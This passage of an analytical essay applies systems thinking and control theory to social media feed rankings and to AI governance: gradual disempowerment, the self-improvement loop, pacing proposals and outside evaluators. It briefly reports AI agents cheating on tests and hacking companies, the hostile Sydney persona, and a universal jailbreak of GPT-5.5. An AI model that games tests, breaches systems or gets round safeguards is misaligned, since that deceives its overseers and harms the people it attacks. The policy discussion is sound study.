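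Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test, comparing five alternative rankings with the platforms' own on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Two rankings promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of those rankings also demoted toxic posts. The third showed posts that contradict political stereotypes, the fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

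Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. All five had effects in the same direction, but only two were significant on their own: promoting bridging posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042), and adding news (0.044). The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

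Time use also changed little. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. X's own ranking was therefore not maximizing the time these people spent on the site, so a platform may be able to reduce hostility without losing their attention. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those shown added news or posts that contradicted stereotypes, although adding news was among the most effective ways to reduce polarization.

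The evidence that changing a feed's ranking affects polarization is reasonable but not strong. The pooled result is barely statistically significant, and it is one of ten planned outcomes. But it agrees with the earlier trial on X, and the researchers preregistered their analysis. Like the letters to electricity customers, a new ranking has a small effect on each person but is cheap to extend to millions.

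Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, for two reasons. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read their feeds on phones. Politicians and journalists might also write more constructive posts if they found that such posts reached more people. Both arguments are plausible, but a trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers can't test the second, because hardly any writer would notice a difference in reach.

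Platforms sometimes change the ranking for everyone. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three changes that Facebook made to its feed, including one in 2016 that favoured friends and family and one in 2021 that reduced political news. The political share of people's feeds changed immediately and stayed changed, but the number of political posts they saw barely changed, so the amount of other content must have changed. A regulator who monitored only the share would have greatly overestimated the change in people's exposure to politics.

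### Tests on simulated users

Simulations can cover whole networks, including the slow loop of people deciding whom to follow. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 users simulated with a language model. Each user had a profile based on a real American survey respondent, and could post, repost and follow others. In the basic version, half of each user's feed came from accounts they followed and half from widely reposted posts by strangers.

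Only about 8 percent of links between users crossed party lines. The most-followed tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes, most of them in a more extreme form than a real platform would accept.

| Change | Main result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Chronological order for strangers' posts | Attention much more equal, but extreme users gained relative influence |
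| Fewer widely reposted posts | Attention somewhat more equal |
| More posts from the other party | Little effect |
| More bridging posts | Links across parties rose to about 13 percent and extreme users lost influence, but attention became slightly less equal |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little effect on the network, but more following and reposting |
| Hidden biographies | Little effect |

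The chronological feed had the largest effect on inequality. It cut the link between a post's popularity and its visibility, and the most popular user's following fell from 203 to 56. Meadows would predict this result from weakening a reinforcing loop.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the basic architecture of social media, because they appeared even without a recommendation algorithm. But their basic version filled half of the feed with popular posts by strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. Their better evidence is that users still mostly followed others in their own party after the chronological feed removed this feature. The correlation between partisanship and popularity was also weak, averaging 0.11 and falling to 0.01 in one of the five runs.

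It is also unclear how closely language models imitate people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) partly tests this. In its simulation of 13,835 users, moving news up the feed increased engagement with news more than adding news or attaching a celebrity's name to it. For added news, the simulated users changed in the same direction as people in a comparable study. That supports using simulations to screen ideas, but clicking on news is much easier to imitate than a change in how someone feels about the other party.

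### Parameter, rule or goal?

If Meadows's ranking holds for feeds, changing a feed's goal should have a larger effect than changing its rules, and changing its rules should have a larger effect than changing its numbers. Most of the interventions are hard to classify, so the table gives more than one possible place for each of these.

| Intervention | Possible places on Meadows's list | Effect on feelings about the other party |
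|---|---|---|
| Fewer like-minded sources | Numbers (12) or information flows (6) | None detected |
| Chronological feed | Reinforcing loops (7), rules (5) or goals (3) | None detected on Facebook, Instagram or X |
| Ranking by what users say they want | Information flows (6) or goals (3) | No significant difference from ranking by engagement |
| Added news | Information flows (6) | Polarization index lower by 0.044 standard deviations |
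| Bridging posts up, toxic posts down | Numbers (12), rules (5) or goals (3) | Polarization index lower by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Hostile political posts down | Numbers (12), rules (5) or goals (3) | 2.1 degrees warmer |

The simplified score shows why the last two interventions are hard to place. If engineers subtract a penalty, p, from the score of every hostile post, the size of p affects what kind of change they have made. With replies weighted at 2, the angry political post scores 0.14 and the dog post 0.12, so any penalty above 0.02 puts the dog post first. This looks like a change to a number. A penalty above 3 amounts to a rule, because no post can score more than 3 and every hostile post would therefore fall below every other post. Introducing a penalty of any size also changes the platform's goal, since the platform is now pursuing something other than engagement. The same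 line of code could therefore rank twelfth, fifth or third as a leverage point.

Researchers disagree about whether changing a ranking algorithm is a structural change or a minor adjustment. Stray and colleagues call a new ranking algorithm a structural change that alters incentives. Larooij and Törnberg write that better online debate will take more than "technical tweaks". The changes they tested include promoting bridging posts, which Stray and colleagues also tried.

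Whether the evidence supports Meadows depends on how the interventions are classified. If penalizing hostile posts changes the feed's goal, an intervention that Meadows ranks high worked, while cutting like-minded sources, which changes a number, did not. If penalizing hostile posts also changes only a number, an intervention she ranks low did more than the chronological feed, which removed engagement from the ranking altogether. The trials also differ in platform, year and length, so they would be weak evidence even if everyone agreed on the classification.

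A defender of the list could fairly reply that none of these trials changed the goal of the whole system. The companies still made their money by selling attention to advertisers, and the researchers' changes were added to algorithms that still optimized for engagement. As in the housing example, a strong feedback loop may keep moving toward its own target and counteract outside changes. No trial has yet tested what would happen if a platform made its money another way.

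Meadows's vocabulary is more useful here than her ranking of leverage points. Treating followed accounts as a stock helps explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little, and treating popularity as a reinforcing loop suggests that a chronological feed could spread attention more evenly. Both ideas are specific about what to change and could turn out to be wrong, and neither depends on whether rules rank above information flows.

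### Opinions as states, recommendations as inputs

Control theorists treat a feed as a closed loop, in which recommendations affect opinions and people's responses affect later recommendations. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models a single user and an issue with two sides. The model's state consists of the user's opinion and four running totals kept by the recommender, two for each side. In typical runs, one side comes to dominate the recommendations. The paper derives formulas for the system's average path once this has happened, and they closely match the simulated paths.

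Later models include many users and topics. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) uses an equation that can be written, with slightly different letters, as

dX/dt = −LX − D(X − X₀) + (U − X) + (XCᵀ − X)

Here X holds every user's opinion on every topic, and U holds the recommendations. The first term pulls users towards the people they are connected to, the second towards their own inner beliefs X₀, and the third towards what the platform recommends. The last term lets a user's opinion on one topic affect their opinion on another.

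This system passes Kalman's rank test because every opinion has its own recommendation, which makes B the identity matrix, and that already has full rank. The platform has an input at every node, so there is no need to look for driver nodes.

But the platform's power over opinions is limited, because a recommendation can only be so extreme. Take a user with no connections and a single topic, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last term is then zero, and the opinion settles at

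x = (d·x₀ + u) / (d + 1)

where d is the strength of the user's attachment to their inner belief. If that belief is neutral (x₀ = 0) and d is 4, even a feed of the most extreme posts (u = 1) moves the opinion only to 0.2. With d = 1 it would move to 0.5. The rank is the same in both cases.

The inputs also belong to the platform, not the public. A regulator who can set only one ranking weight for everyone has one input for millions of users. If two users respond to that weight in exactly the same way, the regulator can't use it to change the difference between their opinions.

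How a platform uses its inputs depends on its objective. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) designs controllers that maximize engagement, including one that chooses recommendations by predicting how opinions will develop. Such a controller could increase engagement by moving people towards opinions that make them engage more, even though changing opinions isn't its objective. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) instead requires the system to settle at a state that is best by a chosen criterion. The mathematics works for any criterion, so someone still has to decide which one to use.

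The platform also needs to know the state it is trying to control. It can see clicks and replies, but it has to infer users' opinions and wishes from them. The Twitter audit found that clicks and replies are poor measures of those wishes for political posts, since the algorithm that keeps people on the site longer picked political tweets they liked less. A controller that relies on engagement data may therefore steer towards the wrong state even if its model is otherwise correct. Surveys would be a better measure, but platforms rarely have survey answers about individual posts.

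The theorems in this literature are about the models' equations. For example, opinions in the 2026 model settle at a fixed equilibrium once the recommendations stop, if people's inner beliefs stay constant. Real opinions may behave differently, and the trial on X provides a rough test. In a linear model with fixed connections, switching the algorithm on and switching it off should have equal and opposite effects over the same period. Switching it on moved political views by 0.12 standard deviations, so switching it off should have moved them by about −0.12, but the measured change was +0.02.

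The two groups of users differed, so this does not refute the model outright. But the model's most likely fault is that it keeps L, the matrix of connections, fixed, while people on X followed new accounts and kept following them. A better model would make those connections part of the state. That would make it nonlinear, so Kalman's test would apply only to small changes. To predict what a new default feed would do, researchers would also have to measure how quickly people follow the accounts a feed shows them and how often they later unfollow them.

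## Institutions that depend on AI, and proposals to slow and supervise it

People who dislike how an algorithm ranks their feed can close the app, but they would find it much harder to avoid AI systems that did most of the work in companies, government offices and the media. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could slowly lose their influence over these institutions, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

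### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures provide people with a fair amount of what they want. First, people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, institutions need people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas, so an institution that treats people badly enough damages itself. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied in every society so far. In Meadows's terms it is a balancing loop, and it weakens wherever an AI system can replace a person.

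In the United States, labour earns about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of it. Companies mostly make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI systems did the work, the income would go to someone else, and companies would increasingly produce for whoever received it. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would speed up the change.

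Governments need taxes from productive citizens and the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that gets its revenue from the profits of AI companies to today's "rentier states", which get theirs from oil and depend less on their citizens. Automated surveillance and policing would also make protest less of a threat to such a state.

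Cultures have always needed people to spread their ideas, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas themselves. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot showed an emotional and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

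The three systems can also weaken each other. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the economic problem, but citizens now depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs revenue from them.

### Remedies and objections

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy:

- measuring how much influence people still have
- limiting AI, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue or restricting what AI systems may own
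- strengthening people's influence, for example with faster democratic procedures or AI delegates that argue for a person's interests
- research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving people

Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more valuable the work a limit prevents, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts strict limits on its own may fall behind one that does not. Meadows would also rank the fourth remedy, which concerns goals and paradigms, far above taxes. But that remedy is the vaguest, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

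*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a direct critique of the argument, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because people keep some bargaining power as long as important tasks need them. If AI did 90 percent of the work in a power station but the station could not run without its remaining staff, a strike could still shut it down.

People can also have influence without being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote alongside people who work, and that Norway built its democracy before it found oil. Both replies are fair, but they suggest that strong institutions can outlast the dependence that produced them, perhaps for a long time.

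Some also hope that people will keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a counterexample, because it held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Few aristocrats starved, so the example supports the claim that owners can lose influence better than it supports the paper's more extreme claim that people might be unable to afford food or land.

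### A link that fades

Kulveit and colleagues make their argument in words. The following model is not theirs and its numbers are invented, but it allows both methods to be applied to the argument. Let x be how far an institution has moved from what people want:

dx/dt = −d·x + p + h·u

Here p is a steady pressure away from people's interests, such as competition from rivals that have automated more. The number d is the strength of the balancing loop that exists because the institution needs people. The input u is people's deliberate effort to correct the institution, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The number h is the strength of the link from that effort to the institution.

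If nobody pushes, the institution's distance from what people want, x, settles at p/d. With p at 0.1, a fall in d from 1 to 0.1 raises x from 0.1 to 1. To keep x at zero, people have to push with a force of p/h. Suppose h starts at 1 and halves every five years.

| Years from now | Strength of the human link, h | Rank | Push needed to keep x at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
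| 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1.6 |

The system passes Kalman's test in every row and would fail only if h were exactly zero. But people can push no harder than 1, so after about 17 years they can no longer hold the institution in place. By then they use a hundred times as much control energy each year as they did at the start.

The model can also represent the claim that institutions weaken each other. If the economy, the state and culture each have d at 1 and pass on 0.4 of their own departure to each of the other two, all three settle at 0.5 instead of 0.1 when nobody intervenes. If each passed on 0.5 or more, the departures would grow without limit.

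Every institution in this diagram affects itself and both others, so a structural analysis would imply that one input is enough. Suppose people therefore push only on the state. With h at 1, holding the state at zero takes a push of 0.23, because the other two institutions keep pulling it away, and those two still settle at 0.17. Holding all three at zero takes a push of only 0.1 on each, and about 45 percent less control energy in total. If h fades as in the table, people can hold the state alone for about ten years, but all three together for nearly 17. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that a remedy has to cover several domains at once, provided that people can act on all of them.

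None of this shows that h is falling. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. These would measure how much an institution uses AI, but not how well it responds to people. To estimate h, researchers would need to measure how much an institution changes when people push it. They could compare government agencies that automated at different times and see how often a complaint or an election result changed what each agency did. They would also need to know how strongly a change in one institution affects the others, and how fast an institution recovers from a mistake when nobody campaigns about it.

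The theory predicts that agencies will become less responsive as they need fewer staff and less public cooperation, even if their legal duties stay the same. Such data would count against the theory if they showed that heavily automated agencies respond just as well as others.

### Leverage zones for responsible AI

Nabavi and Browne (2023), in *Leverage zones in Responsible AI*, applied Meadows's list of leverage points to AI. They condensed her twelve points into four zones and added a first step, deciding which zone a problem belongs to. The resulting Five Ps are problem, parameter, process, pathway and purpose. Their main example is a social media company whose AI spreads misinformation and extremism.

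| Zone | What it covers | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Visible flaws that engineers can fix | Adjust the algorithm to reduce bias |
| Process | Feedback in how people design, build and use AI | Recruit more diverse teams, train staff, publish guidelines |
| Pathway | Information, rules and power | Set up review boards, agree principles with other companies |
| Purpose | Goals, values and worldviews | Aim for social cohesion instead of engagement |

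Nabavi and Browne present the zones as a way to help engineers, lawyers and managers discuss the same problem, and they supply questions for each zone, such as who has access to what information. This is a sensible use of Meadows's list. They also observe that a for-profit company is unlikely to support changes that threaten its revenue, which helps explain why so much work on responsible AI stays in the parameter zone.

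They offer no evidence that deeper interventions work better. They collected no data and acknowledge that no long-term experiment has shown that policies improve when people use Meadows's list. They consider controlled experiments inconceivable in real policy. That is too pessimistic for their own example, since researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to different social media feeds.

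Their diagram also shows effort rising along with leverage, but without estimates of both, the zones cannot show where to intervene first.

### How strong is the research loop?

The most urgent proposals of 2026 concern a reinforcing loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. A diagram of this loop does not show how fast AI will improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that feedback alone does not determine the pattern of growth, because shortages of chips, energy or data may limit it.

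*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the loop's strength by multiplying the strengths of its links. Each link's strength is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and chips, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless those numbers keep growing.

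The calculation follows one round of the feedback loop between better algorithms and faster research. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, the score of Anthropic's Claude models rose by 16 points, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, so 0.065 points add nearly 0.6 percent to research effort. In recent years algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that 0.6 percent more effort eventually improves algorithms by another 0.6 percent.

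On these figures, the loop's strength is therefore about 0.6. To reach 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent instead of 9. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. They also expect the true strength to be rising.

The result depends heavily on its inputs. The next table applies their formula to other estimates that they cite but do not use in this calculation. A survey of technical workers gave productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year by one estimate, instead of threefold.

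| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Loop strength if algorithms improve threefold a year | Loop strength if they improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 times | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The tenfold column is based on the assumption that research effort still only triples each year. If effort also grew faster, the strengths would be lower. But the loop sustains itself in the bottom right corner, so the available data do not rule out a self-sustaining loop.

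Faster progress doesn't settle the question either. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's internal data. METR found that the company is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much. METR also concluded that AI on its own cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR.

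*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the self-improvement loop has become self-sustaining. In its model, more productive researchers can speed up progress without making the loop self-sustaining, and the loop can become self-sustaining before anyone notices an acceleration. A regulator who waited to see one could therefore act too late, much as a city that monitored only the rank would notice a broken link too late.

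### Slowing the loop

Meadows preferred slowing a reinforcing loop to strengthening the brakes around it. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, slowing the loop has a greater effect when the loop is close to sustaining itself. While the loop's strength is below 1, it multiplies the growth of outside inputs by 1/(1 − strength). Reducing the strength from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers this multiplier from 2.5 to 2, while an equal reduction from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it from 10 to 5.

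When people act also matters. As long as the loop's strength stays below 1, halving the growth in the number of researchers and chips eventually halves the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Above 1, progress would accelerate even if these inputs stopped growing, at least until a shortage of chips weakened the loop again.

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*) and more than 1,300 a week later, when the congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in a statement of 4 August. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They wanted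 the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on 12 September, calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves far faster than political institutions. This is Meadows's point about delays. If a law takes two years to pass and AI development doubles its speed, the law passes after what would once have been four years of progress. Slowing development and speeding up legislation would both help, but speeding up legislation is harder for most legislatures.

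None of this specifies what to slow, and different restrictions would affect different parts of the research loop. Fortune reports that the US government had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, and had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Restrictions like these keep customers from using a model, but the research loop can continue as long as the company's own researchers have access. They slow the loop only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for more chips.

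Limits on chips and data centres act on the loop more directly. Local opposition already imposes some limits by accident. Cunningham and colleagues note that it stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition is poorly targeted, because it affects hospitals and shops that use AI as much as it affects AI research.

Companies could also share less with each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that shared improvements can make the whole field self-sustaining even when no single company is. Suppose each of four companies has a loop of strength 0.45 and gains another 0.2 from each of the other three, giving the field a strength of 1.05. Stopping one company entirely would lower the field's strength to 0.85, while halving what all four share would lower it to 0.75. These numbers are invented, and the staff and customers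 of a company that stopped would probably move to its rivals.

### Letting outsiders see

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company would add an information flow, which Meadows ranks one place above reinforcing loops as a leverage point. Anthropic has committed to having such evaluators as part of its pledge on pacing. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow them in at least some form.

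Evaluators could supply data missing from estimates of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend running AI systems for research, and little on how much a better model speeds up that research. They list data that companies could safely publish, including spending on each kind of input and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

Disclosure could help other AI developers move faster, a risk that disclosing factory emissions did not carry. McCandlish defended Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that an explanation of the speedup could be "a roadmap for others to go faster". He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Giving evaluators confidential access avoids part of this problem, but the public then has to trust the evaluators.

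Information also changes nothing unless someone can act on it. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round them, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final version, and points out that companies are not obliged to listen to such evaluators. In control theory terms, these evaluators can measure the system but have no input to it. The power to delay a release or a training run would give them one.

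### Rules that bind and rules that don't

At the end of September 2026, the leaders of the major technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*, it allows the companies to agree on safety standards and urges them to bring in embedded evaluators. The accord is "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

Several states have passed binding laws. In September the sponsors of three of them issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), citing reports of AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked real companies. A federal law could override such laws. By early December Amodei had published a second essay, which sets out five elements he thinks AI legislation should contain. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei offers them as a minimum and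 opposes a broad override of state laws.

| Proposal | Place on Meadows's list | Status in early December 2026 | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Reinforcing loops (7) | A request to the US government | A choice of what to slow, and by how much |
| Amodei's essays | Reinforcing loops (7) and rules (5) | A call to the industry and proposals for legislation | Agreement from other companies and countries |
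| Embedded evaluators | Information flows (6) | Anthropic committed, OpenAI allowing some form | Power to act on what they find |
| White House accord | Rules (5) | Signed, but voluntary | Enforcement |

Meadows's list puts the accord above the letter, because rules rank above reinforcing loops. Her advice about growth favors the letter, since the letter is about speed and safety standards are brakes. The ranking also doesn't distinguish a rule that a court can enforce from a promise, and that difference probably matters more than the two places between rules and loops. In the model of the fading link, a promise that companies can abandon under pressure has a small h exactly when p is large.

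The proposals also depend on each other. Limiting speed requires a way to measure it, and measuring it is useless if nobody has the authority to enforce the limit. Ranking the proposals separately hides this dependence, as it did with electricity displays and prices.

### The case against slowing

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of the proposals, considers how much an 18-month pause might set back cancer treatment. If AI does shorten the search for cures, people would die because of the delay. This objection is stronger against a pause than against a slowdown, because on METR's figures Anthropic could halve its speed and still develop AI about as fast as it did in late 2025.

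The podcast also discusses whether ordinary product liability would be enough. A company that has to pay for the damage its products cause has a reason to be careful, and a court can set damages afterward without having to predict anything. But liability is a slow balancing loop, because it acts only after harm has happened and a case has gone through the courts. It also works badly when the damage is more than the company could pay for.

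Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. OpenAI has since proposed a measure, the perplexity of its base models, which is how poorly a model predicts the next word in a text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it covers only the first stage of training, so a company that improved its models mainly in later stages would appear to have slowed down. Limiting an input such as chips avoids this problem because inspectors can count them, although better algorithms would gradually get more out of each chip.

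Critics also doubt that anyone will slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly believe a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. This is an argument for a common rule rather than against slowing down, and it explains why the signatories wrote to a government instead of their own managers.

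A rule covering all American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that its latest model was three to six months behind the leading ones. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, that lead would last six months to a year. In an 18-month pause, it would last only three to six months. The lead might last somewhat longer in either case, because companies that are behind learn partly from those ahead and would have less to copy.
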